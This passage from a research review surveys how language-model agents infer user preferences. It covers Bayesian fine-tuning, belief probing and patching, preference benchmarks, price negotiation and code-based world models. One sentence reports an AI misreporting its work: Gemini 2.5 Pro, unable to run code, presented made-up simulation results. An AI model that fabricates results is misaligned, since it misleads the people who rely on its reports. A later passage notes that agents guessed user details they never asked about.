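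The trained models also learned more from informative choices. If two flights differ only in price, the user's choice between them reveals more about the user than a choice between flights that differ in every way. Untrained Gemma was not sensitive to this difference, but both trained versions were, and the one trained on the observer's guesses was considerably more sensitive than the other.

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with four features and hidden weights, so success there shows that the models hadn't simply learned facts about flights. The shopping task is harder because it uses descriptions of real products, and users have goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt. Flight training got models a good part of the way to the 81 to 84 per cent reached by models trained directly on shopping. But a heuristic such as "recommend whatever most resembles the user's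 earlier choices" could transfer too. It applies to shirts as readily as to flights and doesn't require a belief about why the user made those choices.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to play the user. The untrained models did well from the start and never improved. Most people want cheap flights, so a general assumption about travellers produces good recommendations for most of them. A company that tested its assistant only on typical customers could easily mistake this performance for learning. The trained models improved from round to round, and those trained on the observer's guesses beat the observer, partly because its all-or-nothing update works very badly for people who sometimes choose against their stated preferences. An observer that allowed for such choices would be harder to beat.

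### Behaviour under shuffled and noisy evidence

A model that agrees with the Bayesian observer might not reach its answers by Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined whether Qiu and colleagues' models do, and set four requirements. The model must act as a Bayesian would, its activations must represent the right beliefs, its recommendations must depend on those beliefs, and it must turn the beliefs into choices correctly.

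The main comparison is between two versions of Gemma 2 9B. The *guess-trained* model learned from the observer's recommendations, and the *answer-trained* model learned from the users' true choices. Both had the same starting model and training procedure, so any difference between them comes from their training answers.

Tsvilodub and colleagues measure *Bayes accuracy*, the share of recommendations that match the observer's. This differs from accuracy about the user because a model that makes the same sensible mistake as the observer counts as correct. The guess-trained model scored 0.84, the answer-trained model scored 0.69, and the starting model was close to chance.

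Three further test sets altered the evidence. One shuffled the first four rounds. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of the separate choices, so their order should not affect a Bayesian's final belief. A model that relied mainly on the latest choice, or on the earliest ones, would give different answers. Another set replaced one of the user's choices with a random one, and the third replaced three. The Bayesian observer usually still reaches a reasonable belief after one random choice, but three leave it with little useful evidence, and its accuracy at predicting the user falls from 81 to 42 per cent.

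Both trained models passed. Neither shuffling nor one random choice significantly changed their Bayes accuracy, but three random choices lowered it, as Tsvilodub and colleagues had expected.

These checks can expose some heuristics, but others would pass. An assistant that only counted how often the user had taken the cheapest flight would get the same total whatever order the choices came in, and one stray choice would rarely change which count was highest. A stronger test would compare a model's choices directly with those of rival heuristics. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* does this in a different task, where a model decides what to show a learner. It fits the model's choices both with a Bayesian teacher, who infers what the learner is missing, and with simpler rules.

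The trained models' mistakes revealed more than their overall scores. When the guess-trained model disagreed with the observer, it gave the observer's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and the observer's last choice 17 per cent. The answer-trained model gave them 48 and 26 per cent, so it was worse at telling the second-best flight from the worst. The guess-trained model's uncertainty also matched the observer's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the answer-trained model.

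### Reading a belief and replacing it

Tsvilodub and colleagues next trained probes to read the observer's beliefs from the models' activations. For each feature, the probe had to recover a probability for each of the five possible weights. They scored it with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) · log[p(w) / q(w)]

where p is the observer's belief, q is the probe's answer and the sum runs over the five weights. The divergence is zero when the two match. A probe that always answered "one fifth each" would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

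For the belief held just before the final round, the best divergence was 0.25 in the guess-trained model and 0.40 in the answer-trained model. The beliefs became readable about a third of the way through the network's 42 layers. In the starting model, which was given the same conversations, the probe did no better than the even guess. If a simple probe could extract the beliefs from the text alone, it should have succeeded there too, so further training must have made the beliefs easier to read. The starting model might still hold some of the same information in a form that a simple probe misses.

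So both trained models represent beliefs about the user. To find out whether they use them, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced the beliefs, a technique that researchers call *patching*. They took the 500 training conversations in which the observer was surest that the user wanted, for example, long flights, and averaged the model's activations over them. In a new conversation, they blended this average v into the model's own activations h:

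h′ = (1 − α)·h + α·v

They set α to 0.5 and made the change in eight layers at once, starting where the user reveals the fourth choice and continuing for the next 32 tokens (the small pieces of text the model processes).

The observer's recommendation is again the right answer. If the observer adopts the new belief about long flights, its recommendation changes in roughly a third of conversations, and a model that uses its belief should change its recommendation in the same conversations. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of two rates: how often the model switches to the right flight when it should switch, and how often it keeps its recommendation in the remaining conversations. A model that ignored the patch would score 0 on switching and 1 on staying, for an average of 0.5.

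The guess-trained model scored 0.77. The answer-trained model scored 0.52, or 0.54 in the paper's breakdown by feature, barely better than ignoring the patch. Adding a random pattern of the same size hardly changed any recommendations, so the effect in the guess-trained model came from the content of the patch. The effect was also larger when the new belief differed more from the old one. Among conversations where the observer's choice changed, the model changed its recommendation in 66 per cent of those with the smallest shifts in belief and 88 per cent of those with the largest.

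In the guess-trained model's last layers, a probe could still decode the belief, but patching it there had no effect on the decision. Patching a single layer at a single position also had no effect, which suggests that the belief is spread across much of the text.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested how the guess-trained model forms its belief. A Bayesian can update after every choice and carry the result forward, or keep all the evidence and combine it at the end. The researchers blocked information flow between parts of the conversation so that only one method was possible. Bayes accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when the model could only combine evidence at the end, and to 0.56 when it could only carry a running belief. The model therefore seems to rely mostly on combining evidence at the end, though it apparently uses both methods to some extent. If so, it may not have a single stored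 belief that it revises after each choice.

The answer-trained model's low patching score is weaker evidence than the guess-trained model's high one, because Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and positions that worked best for the guess-trained model. The answer-trained model might use its beliefs at other layers or positions. The score also depends on the type of edit. When the researchers added a direction to the activations instead of blending in an average, the guess-trained model's score dropped to 0.59, even though blending had shown that its beliefs affect its recommendations.

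Patching the guess-trained model's beliefs into the answer-trained model raised the answer-trained model's score from 0.52 to 0.61. Patching in the other direction lowered the guess-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore help, but the answer-trained model benefits less from them than the guess-trained model does.

### From beliefs to choices

The last requirement concerns how a model turns its beliefs into a recommendation. Tsvilodub and colleagues took the beliefs that the probe had read from each model and entered them into the observer's formula, which calculates the value of each flight exactly. If a model already makes the best use of its beliefs, the formula should not improve its recommendations.

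With the calculator, the guess-trained model's Bayes accuracy rose only from 0.84 to 0.86, so its remaining errors come mostly from imperfect beliefs. The answer-trained model's accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.78. The calculator reduced the gap between the two models from 15 points to 8, so roughly half of the answer-trained model's disadvantage comes from worse beliefs and half from poor use of them. This division is only approximate because the probe doesn't recover the beliefs perfectly.

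Replacing the beliefs about the user that a probe finds in the answer-trained model's activations hardly affects its recommendations, and a simple outside formula uses those beliefs better than the model does. An examiner who skipped these tests could easily be misled, because the model agrees with the observer far more often than chance and keeps its accuracy when the evidence is shuffled. Together with the probe result, this would reasonably suggest that the model works out what users want and recommends flights accordingly. The model must use the user's earlier choices somehow, since it couldn't reach 0.69 otherwise, but the experiments don't show how.

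The contrast is clearest in Gemma. In Llama 3 8B, patching had a smaller effect on the guess-trained model, and the exact calculator added 3 points for the guess-trained model and 10 for the answer-trained one. In Qwen 2.5 7B, patching the guess-trained model had almost no effect, and the calculator helped both models about equally, by 7 and 6 points. Qiu and colleagues had already found that Qwen, after training on the observer's guesses, recommended the right flight 68 per cent of the time, although the preferences it stated when asked implied the right flight only 36 per cent of the time. Training on the observer's guesses improved recommendations in all three models, but clear evidence that the recommendations depend on beliefs comes from Gemma and, to a lesser extent, Llama.

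When a language model makes poor use of its beliefs, an outside program can use them instead. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the flight task so that the agent can question the user before its final recommendation. The language model estimates how likely each preference is and how the user would answer each question. An algorithm then calculates how much a question is expected to improve the recommendation, and the agent asks it only if that gain outweighs the burden on the user. Across four tasks, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It still depends on the language model for good estimates.

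### Larger and newer models

The models that Tsvilodub and colleagues examined have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are far less capable than current ones. They also answered without first working through the problem in writing. Newer studies test whether size, written reasoning and access to code make a difference.

Making a model larger seems to improve its beliefs more than its use of them. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a series of film ratings by a user who belonged to one of four types. The models had to infer the user's type and predict the user's rating of another film. Error is the percentage of probability that would have to move to turn the model's answer into the Bayesian one. From the 3-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, error about the user's type fell from 61% to 45%, but error in the predicted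 rating rose from 28% to 53%. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. Some error was unavoidable because the prompt gave only each type's average rating, while the Bayesian observer knew the full spread, but this doesn't explain why the larger models' predictions were worse. Overconfidence might, since the larger models often became too certain in a separate coin-flipping test.

Written reasoning makes a much bigger difference. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify invented proteins. The prompt explained how the eight possible classes differed and how each of the six experiments worked. Without reasoning, every model's final probability on the true class was at least 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact agent throughout. The reasoning models set up Bayes' rule correctly, and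 their remaining mistakes were in arithmetic.

In a harder version of the task, no formula gives the answer, so the agent has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need to simulate, but it could not run code and reported made-up simulation results. When Filbry and colleagues gave it a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact agent.

So the difficulty of the calculation is no longer a good reason to doubt that an agent with tools could update its beliefs correctly. But the protein prompts state how likely each result is for each class, and an agent in a business isn't given such probabilities. It has to decide how preferences lead to purchases, and no one can tell from the purchases alone whether it decided correctly.

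Order effects persist in some stronger models. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a language model's final belief depended on the order of the evidence, while a standard statistical method given the same data reached the same result regardless of order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested models closer to the frontier by placing the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of otherwise neutral items. Position had no detectable effect on GPT-5.6-sol, but Claude Opus 5 gave the evidence less weight when it came first. The review *Everything Is Prediction* treats sensitivity to order as a direct violation of what Bayesian prediction requires. Failing an order test is therefore good evidence that a model isn't doing exact Bayesian updating, but a model could also pass by using a heuristic that ignores order.

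An agent also needs to hold the same beliefs from one conversation to the next. Filbry and colleagues tested this with bets. If a model gives one outcome a 60 per cent chance and the only alternative 50 per cent, someone could sell it a bet on each for a total of $1.10, and the model would lose 10 cents because exactly one bet pays out $1. For almost every model and type of question, more than half of the scenarios allowed a guaranteed loss like this when the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations. When they asked the same questions within one conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Because the models could keep their probabilities consistent when they could see their earlier answers, Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents keep an explicit record of their beliefs, which would also let people inspect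 them.

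## Inferring preferences from conversations and purchase histories

Outside tasks like the flight task, people reveal what they want through complaints, searches and purchases. Researchers have no exact Bayesian observer to compare an agent with there, so they compare its answer with either a preference they assigned to a simulated user or what a real person later bought.

Several heuristics could produce these answers, such as recommending what most people like, guessing from a stereotype or repeating the person's latest choice. If a language model plays the user, the agent may also benefit from hints that a real person wouldn't give.

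### Past conversations

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can learn preferences that depend on the situation. In its example, a researcher who wants help with a paper prefers to emphasise classical methods if the co-author is Dr Chen and computational methods if it is Dr Park. A language model generated 252 personas, each with eight "context factors", such as people, places or tools, and a preference tied to each factor.

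Each simulated conversation starts with a request that mentions the factor but not the preference. A simulated assistant answers, and the simulated user scores how well the answer fits the hidden preference, from 1 to 10. The user then complains in a way that hints at the preference, and the conversation continues until the assistant gets a 10. The model under test reads eight such conversations and a new request, then describes the preference that applies to the request.

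The benchmark has 756 cases of three kinds. In the "consistent" cases, at least one earlier conversation involves the same factor and preference as the new request. The "contrastive" cases add a conversation about a different factor in which the user wanted the opposite. In the "changing" cases, the user once wanted the opposite for the same factor and later changed their mind.

To score an answer, GPT-4o splits the true preference and the inferred one into short checklist items. It gives each item 1 if the other preference covers it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. *Precision* is the average score of the inferred items, and *recall* is the average score of the true items. Suppose a user wants numbered steps with a check after each section, and the model infers "numbered steps, short sentences and a friendly tone". Only the numbered steps match, so precision is one third and recall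 is one half.

The table gives precision and recall, in per cent, for five of the ten models tested in August 2025. For the last column, Kim and colleagues removed every conversation that didn't share the relevant preference.

| Model | All eight conversations | Relevant conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.1 / 64.6 | 69.6 / 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.0 / 59.5 | 62.8 / 81.2 |
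| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 40.1 / 63.5 | 62.6 / 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 / 52.1 | 57.1 / 77.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 / 30.7 | 46.8 / 59.8 |

Much of the difficulty was in finding the right conversations. Kim and colleagues examined 50 very poor answers from each of two models and found that DeepSeek-R1 took the preference from the wrong context in 86 per cent of its answers. Llama 3.1 405B did so in 40 per cent, and in another 50 per cent it gave a preference that the request stated or that anyone might have assumed.

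Kim and colleagues expected models to struggle when preferences changed, but eight of the ten scored highest on these cases. This seems to be because models rely more on recent conversations. Scores were higher when the relevant conversations came near the end of the history, as they tend to after a change in preference. The two exceptions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had the highest scores overall.

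CUPID can reveal this bias toward recent conversations, but it can't rule out a more selective strategy, such as finding the latest conversation about Dr Chen. That strategy always finds a relevant conversation because the user's current preference always comes after the abandoned one. The model would still have to work out the preference from the user's complaints.

The models had much less trouble acting on a preference when it was stated. When Kim and colleagues put the true preference in the prompt, nine of the ten models wrote responses that GPT-4o rated at about 8.7 or higher out of 10. Without it, the best average was 7.7. Similar help did not bring Gemma the same success in the flight task, perhaps because writing a response to suit a stated preference is easier than weighing four numerical features.

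### Real purchases

*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,648 cases from the logs of a video platform with a built-in shop, rather than simulated users. Each case includes a history covering at most 60 days, with an average of 187 interactions with products, videos and livestreams. The person then searches at least twice, looks at ten or more items and buys something within half an hour. The model receives the history, one of the searches and the products the person viewed (about 14 on average). Its task is to rank the purchased product first.

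The researchers use two searches from each session: an early one that is often vague, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and a late one that names a type of product, such as "oversized long-sleeve". Much of what people watch has little to do with what they buy next, so the researchers don't need to add noise.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method ranked the purchased product first, as of July 2026. UniSAR is a conventional recommender trained on past searches and purchases. In the "with lookup" rows, agents could search the full product and history records before answering.

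| Method | Vague search | Specific search |
|---|---|---|
| UniSAR, no history | 14.1 | 18.3 |
| UniSAR, with history | 25.9 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.2, no history | 23.8 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5.2, with history | 25.6 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.2, with lookup | 26.2 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5.5, with history | 25.4 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.5, with lookup | 26.6 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with history | 24.1 | 35.1 |

Random ranking would put the purchased product first about 7 per cent of the time, so the models clearly do better than chance. But with a vague search, adding the person's history raised GPT-5.2's score by less than two points, and UniSAR's by almost twelve. Scores also depend heavily on the alternatives in the list. When the researchers replaced the products the person had viewed with random ones from the data set, GPT-5.2 scored 95.9 per cent on the same vague searches, because a model could find the purchased product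 by matching products to the search, with almost no knowledge of the person.

Several controls test whether the models learn about the individual from the history. In one, the model had to pick which of two products the person had bought. GPT-5.2 was right 70.8 per cent of the time with no history, 68.1 per cent with another person's history of the same length, and 83.1 per cent with the right person's history. If it had relied on a stereotype of the platform's typical shopper, it would have done equally well with either history. Given only prices, promotions and delivery terms, it was right 58.2 per cent of the time, so picking the best deal doesn't explain its success either.

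The models also beat a simple similarity rule. An *embedding* turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ranking products by how closely their embeddings matched the search and selected parts of the history put the right product first only 14 to 18 per cent of the time. This is evidence against explaining the models' success by a crude rule of recommending whatever most resembles earlier choices. A subtler rule, such as staying with a familiar brand, could still account for some of it.

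The history therefore contains useful evidence, which models use well when they compare two products but mostly fail to use when they rank fourteen. On a sample of 100 sessions with vague searches, human judges did better than GPT-5.2, ranking the purchased product first in 34 per cent of cases against the model's 25 per cent. With specific searches, the gap narrowed to 40 per cent against 38 per cent.

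Yang, Chen and colleagues had three language models grade each step of the tested models' reasoning to find where it went wrong. Vague searches lowered the grades for understanding what the person was looking for, which made the later steps worse. Agents with lookup also searched the history badly. After a vague search, the graders scored the history records these agents retrieved at 49 out of 100 for usefulness, compared with 68 for product details. Having GPT-4.1 first rewrite the vague search using the history raised the share of correct first choices by 1.7 points on average.

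A purchase is an imperfect record of what someone wanted because, as Yang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it also depends on which products the platform displayed and which were in stock. No model could score 100 per cent, and the best possible score is unknown. The human result shows only that this maximum is probably well above 26 per cent for vague searches.

### Asking the user

An agent that can ask questions can learn a user's preferences without relying on old records. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a travel-planning task in which GPT-4o plays a user who answers indirectly. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might say that they keep a tight schedule. In July 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet asked the most productive questions, but they uncovered only 26 per cent of the user's preferences when it had to recommend one option for each part of the trip, and 31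 per cent when it could recommend several.

An agent can score well in UserBench without learning much about the user. When GPT-4o could recommend several options, its score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 out of 1, even though the share of preferences revealed to it fell from 27 to 15 per cent. Roughly a fifth of the options are acceptable, so five random picks would include an acceptable one about seven times in ten. The simulated user also volunteers a preference when the conversation stalls, and Llama 3.1 8B learned more this way than by asking. Qian and colleagues report volunteered preferences separately, so they aren't mistaken for ones the agent elicited.

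*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (October 2025) used GPT-4o as both user and judge. It found that models can generally uncover hidden preferences through conversation, but their success varies widely with the task.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) tests the newest models covered here. An agent operates a simulated iPhone for a fictional user, with a log of 3,051 past events. Each of the 130 tasks leaves out details. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can infer the restaurant from the log but must ask the user what time to book and for how many people. Claude Opus 5 did best. It carried out 92 per cent of the required operations, but got every detail right in only 48 per cent of the tasks. It was right about 76 per cent of the details it could infer from the log and 51 per cent of those it had to ask about.

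Agents did not ask for most of the details that only the user could supply. Claude Opus 5 requested 44 per cent of them, and Kimi K3 requested 16 per cent. Kimi K3 still got 39 per cent of these details right, so many of its correct answers were probably guesses. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to clear up any uncertainty before starting raised its success rate from 39 to 54 per cent, but more of its questions were then unnecessary.

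Ning and colleagues also measured how much the log helped. A small Qwen model got 35 per cent of the inferable details right without the log and 63 per cent with the 50 most relevant events from it. Giving the model the full log did not improve the result further. The model might therefore have got more than half of its correct answers without any evidence from the user's past.

*Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (Yang, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent understands a customer better after repeated interactions, using a benchmark called BELA. In each of ten rounds, the agent questions the same simulated customer, recommends a product, and receives feedback. The product category changes between rounds, for example from hair gel to rice. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have already scored every product from 0 to 100 for how much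 the customer's persona would like it. *Regret* is the highest score in the category minus the score of the recommended product.

A 2026 revision covers GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All three had lower regret than a rule that recommends the product with the highest customer rating, so popularity doesn't explain their results. But they did worse than a model given the persona, and they didn't improve over the ten rounds. GPT-5.4 improved as it asked questions within a round but carried little over to the next.

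The earlier rounds did contain useful information, and GPT-5.4 could evidently use a good history even though it didn't produce one by itself. Yang, Yen and colleagues ran each round five times with the model, kept a run with good questions, and used it as the history for the next round. Regret then fell from round to round, and the agent needed fewer questions. By the tenth round, it was checking whether the customer still cared about natural materials, an interest that applied across categories.

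### Haggling over a price

A preference for natural materials is easy to put into words, but a seller needs a number. Lei (2026), in *PrefBench*, had language models sell packages of car options to simulated buyers. In each round, a buyer's willingness to pay is

WTP = base + options + looks + brand and technology − fatigue + noise

with a minimum of $1,000. The first four terms depend on the buyer's hidden tastes and budget. Fatigue grows as the bargaining continues, and the simulator draws new noise every round. The buyer accepts any offer that does not exceed this amount. If the offer is higher, the buyer may refuse, propose another price or leave.

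The seller sees the package's list price and its cost (set at half the list price), as well as the buyer's age band, income band, family stage, car ownership and main use for the car. It has five rounds to make a deal and earns the sale price minus the cost. In May 2026, Lei ran 7,500 negotiations with each method.

| Seller | Deals made | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Random offers | 58% | $6,572 |
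| Fixed rule | 73% | $14,774 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99% | $6,749 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 |

The fixed rule starts at about 2.2 times the list price and comes down in steps to 1.1 times. It does not use the buyer's profile, yet it earned more than twice as much as the best language model. The models nearly always closed the deal with their first offer, and Kimi K2.6 did so all 7,500 times.

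A seller learns little from an offer that almost everyone accepts, because acceptance shows only that the buyer would pay at least that much. To learn more, the seller has to offer a price that the buyer might refuse, and the models rarely did. They may have estimated willingness to pay badly, or estimated it reasonably well and then priced too cautiously. Asking each model for its estimate before the first offer would distinguish between these explanations.

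A longer prompt cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's average profit to $4,143. The main runs had extended reasoning switched off, but a reasoning model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, earned only $5,232 over 100 negotiations. Lei doesn't conclude that language models are generally bad at pricing. The fixed rule's opening price also happened to suit these buyers, many of whom would pay far more than the list price.

### Stereotypes, recency and simulated users

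PrefBench generates each buyer's hidden traits partly from the visible profile, so a seller that priced by age and income would be using information that is valid by design. BELA rewards stereotypes even more directly, because the right answers are two language models' predictions of what a person of that description would like. For example, a persona with curly hair gives high scores to products that enhance curls and low scores to straighteners, though many real people with curly hair want to straighten it. Yang, Yen and colleagues say they designed the customers to be learnable rather than realistic.

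CUPID is much less vulnerable to this. The models never see the persona description, and in the contrastive cases the same person wants opposite things in different situations, so no single stereotype fits. APeB's comparison with another person's history is a stronger control, because it uses real people and measures how much each person's own records add.

Few of these tests show how well an agent would do by simply repeating the user's latest choice. iPrefBench includes ten tasks in which the user's habits have changed, for example from window seats to aisle seats. Agents made more mistakes about the user's preferences on these tasks than on the benchmark as a whole. An agent could still pass them by copying the latest booking, though not by picking whatever the user chose most often over the years. A baseline that repeats the latest choice would be easy to add and would show how much of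 each score requires anything better.

Simulated users create a further problem, because the language model that plays the user is usually given the preferences that the agent must infer. *AdaptArena* (September 2026), a test of web agents, gives its simulated users explicit preferences and records their thoughts and actions while browsing. GPT-5 recovered an average of 52 per cent of the preferences from these records alone. Real browsing data doesn't include what shoppers were thinking, so an agent could learn more from the simulated records.

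BELA's simulated customers see the regret and the three best products before they write their feedback, and are told not to reveal either. The agents failed to improve, so any hints that slipped through helped them little. Ning and colleagues checked for leaks by reading the simulated user's answers to four of their agents, and found that 96.6 per cent were accurate and gave only what the agent had asked for. PrefBench avoids leaks because its buyers are formulas. None of this makes simulated users realistic. Most customers are harder to study, and probably harder to satisfy, than a user who always answers accurately and never volunteers anything.

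### Preferences formed during the conversation

All these benchmarks assume that the user already has a preference for the agent to find. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often don't have one yet. For example, a new hiker can't say how deep the tread on a boot should be without knowing what difference the depth makes.

Researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features. Participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions directly. Participants stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after an explanation.

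Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark called CoShop, in which a simulated user starts with opinions on only a few product features. The user forms some opinions when the agent asks, some only when it shows a suitable product, and some only when it explains a technical point. After at most five turns, the agent recommends five products and the user picks one, considering only the features they now have opinions on. The agent and user succeed if this is the product that a real customer bought or rated highly.

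In June 2026, the highest accuracy was 56 per cent for clothes (GPT-5.2), 46 per cent for films and 20 per cent for books (both GPT-4.1 mini). Finding products wasn't the main obstacle for the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94 per cent when it received every preference at the start, but 28 per cent when it had to learn them through conversation. The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but rarely explained anything. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's product descriptions with complete ones, its average accuracy rose from 36 to 46 per cent.

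CoShop has good controls for some of the shortcuts. Recommending the most popular products never succeeded. The model that plays the user sees only the preferences formed so far, so it can't reveal the rest. Two models were also given the user's earlier ratings or purchases, and both became less accurate in all three domains.

The benchmark still models preference formation cautiously. Each user has a target product from the start, and the conversation only makes them aware of what they wanted. Saracay and colleagues also assume that an opinion never changes once it has formed. *AcCoRD* (August 2026) tests agents with users whose preferences change during a task, which UserBench and similar benchmarks leave out. In the sweater study, the researchers checked that people stated a preference after an explanation, but this doesn't show that they would have stated the same one after a different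 explanation.

If the answer depends on the explanation, there may be no fixed quantity for the agent to infer. The earlier calculation for the $50 Premium plan assumed that each customer already knew what Premium was worth to them. A customer who has never used it may have no figure in mind, and might settle on $60 after a good demonstration or $35 after a poor one. If the agent gives the demonstration and the customer then buys, the agent has partly created the preference it seems to have inferred. It can still be right or wrong about how likely the customer is to buy after a particular demonstration, and researchers could test that prediction by varying the demonstration.

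## Agents that write simulators as code

An agent that writes a code world model puts its account of the environment in a file, which an examiner can read, run and compare with what happens. When an agent recommends a product or offers a price, the examiner sees only the recommendation or price, not what the agent inferred about the customer.

### The write-test-repair loop

Most of these agents work in roughly the same way. The agent acts, often at random at first, and records *transitions*, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. A language model writes a program meant to reproduce them. The system runs the program on every recorded state and action and lists the wrong predictions. The language model uses the list to repair the program, and this repeats until no errors remain or the budget runs out. A search algorithm then tries sequences of actions inside the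 program, where mistakes don't affect the real environment. The agent carries out the most promising sequence, records what happens, and repairs the program again if a prediction fails.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, write the test formally. For a program P and a record H, the set of mismatches is

M(P, H) = { i : P's prediction for step i differs from the observation at step i }

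and P passes if this set is empty. A wrong program can pass too, if the record happens not to contain a case that it gets wrong.

Suppose, as an invented example, that customers respond to prices without any randomness, and that the subscription business has this record:

| Month | Price | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | 100 |
| 2 | $32 | 96 |
| 3 | $34 | 92 |
| 4 | $34 | 92 |

The language model might write "customers = 160 − 2 × price", which reproduces the customer counts for all four months. In this program, revenue is highest at $40, where 80 customers bring in $3,200 a month. Trying $50 for a month looks cheap, since it still brings in $3,000 and the customers return when the price comes down.

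But the price has never come down, so the record fits equally well with a rule in which two customers leave for every dollar the price rises and none come back. Under that rule, a month at $50 leaves the business with 60 customers, so it would earn only $2,400 a month if it then cut the price to $40.

The agent can find out by cutting the price from $34 to $32. The program predicts 96 customers at that price. If there are still only 92, the program is wrong, and the agent learns this before trying $50. The language model can then switch to the other rule, which fits all five months. But the repaired program predicts that going back to $34 would lose four more customers, even though everyone who remains has already paid $34. A program that gave each customer a highest acceptable price would also fit the five months, and it would predict no further losses. The agent would need another price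 change to choose between the two programs.

In one of Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to cross a puzzle level with limited energy, and its program treated refuelling stations as reusable when each worked only once. The researchers had switched off the feature that stops the agent at the first failed prediction, so it carried on for 42 more actions, went back to a spent station and ran out of energy.

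Further repairs to a simulator's code don't help if the recorded data can't reveal the error. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) describes a two-joint robot arm whose recorded data included both the joint angles and the fingertip's position. Standard methods for writing code world models, tried with three language models, all produced programs that moved the fingertip as if it weren't attached to the arm.

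### Early systems

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, required the program to fit the record and to be optimistic about reward, meaning that a planner could find a sequence of actions in it that reached the goal. If the planner couldn't, the language model revised the program. This requirement encourages exploration, because an agent whose program makes the goal unreachable has no plan to try, even if the program fits the record. If the program is too optimistic, the agent finds out where it is wrong by acting on the plan. WorldCoder needed less experience than conventional reinforcement learning in simple grid worlds, and could adapt to a new environment by editing its code.

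Dainese, Merler and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, treated writing the program as a search through a tree of candidate programs. At each step, the language model continued a partial program, improved one that made wrong predictions or fixed one that crashed. The system spent more effort on branches that reproduced more of the recorded episodes. Most of the 18 test environments had only ten recorded episodes. The finished programs ran at least ten thousand times faster than a language model asked to predict each step, which matters because a planner may need thousands of predictions to choose one action. The method assumed a deterministic, fully visible environment, whereas a business involves randomness and hidden information.

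### Games with hidden information

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) extended the approach to games with hidden information. The researchers used ten two-player games, including four they invented so that the language model could not have been trained on them. For each game, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules and records of five matches played with random moves. The model wrote Python functions for the legal moves, the effects of each move, what each player can see and the final scores. The researchers turned every recorded transition into a test and returned the failures to the model so that it could fix its code.

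This produced a correct program for all five games that have no hidden information. In the other five, a planner also needs to know what might be hidden, such as the opponent's cards. Gemini wrote an *inference function* for this, which takes everything one player has seen and done and returns a possible history of the whole game, including hidden events. The system checks this history by replaying it through the program to see whether it produces the same observations.

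The task is easier when the records reveal the hidden information after each game, which Lehrach and colleagues call "open deck". In the "closed deck" version, the records contain only what one player saw, so the system can check that an invented history reproduces those observations and that the program doesn't crash, but not that the hidden part is right. In Bargaining, where two players divide items that each values privately, the open-deck inference function passed every test on new positions. The closed-deck function passed every test on the original records but only 67 per cent of those on new positions. The method failed on gin rummy even with an open deck. After 500 calls to the language model, the program reproduced only about three-quarters of new transitions, probably because the scoring has so many stages.

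The inference function is also less suited to inferring an opponent's preferences than to inferring hidden cards. It must return a possible hidden state, but it isn't guaranteed to return likely states more often than unlikely ones. The calculation treats the opponent as choosing randomly among legal moves. If an opponent repeatedly asks for the same item, and could legally have done so whatever its value to them, the requests provide no evidence of that value. Under the noisy-choice rule, they would be the best evidence available.

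To choose a move, the agent runs *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays out possible continuations inside the program and concentrates on the promising ones, using 1,000 simulations per move. The researchers compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly from the same rules and records. The agent won in all five fully visible games and won or tied in four of the five others, although Gemini's frequent forfeits contributed heavily to the gin rummy result. In the fully visible games, it also played about as well as a planner that used the real game's code.

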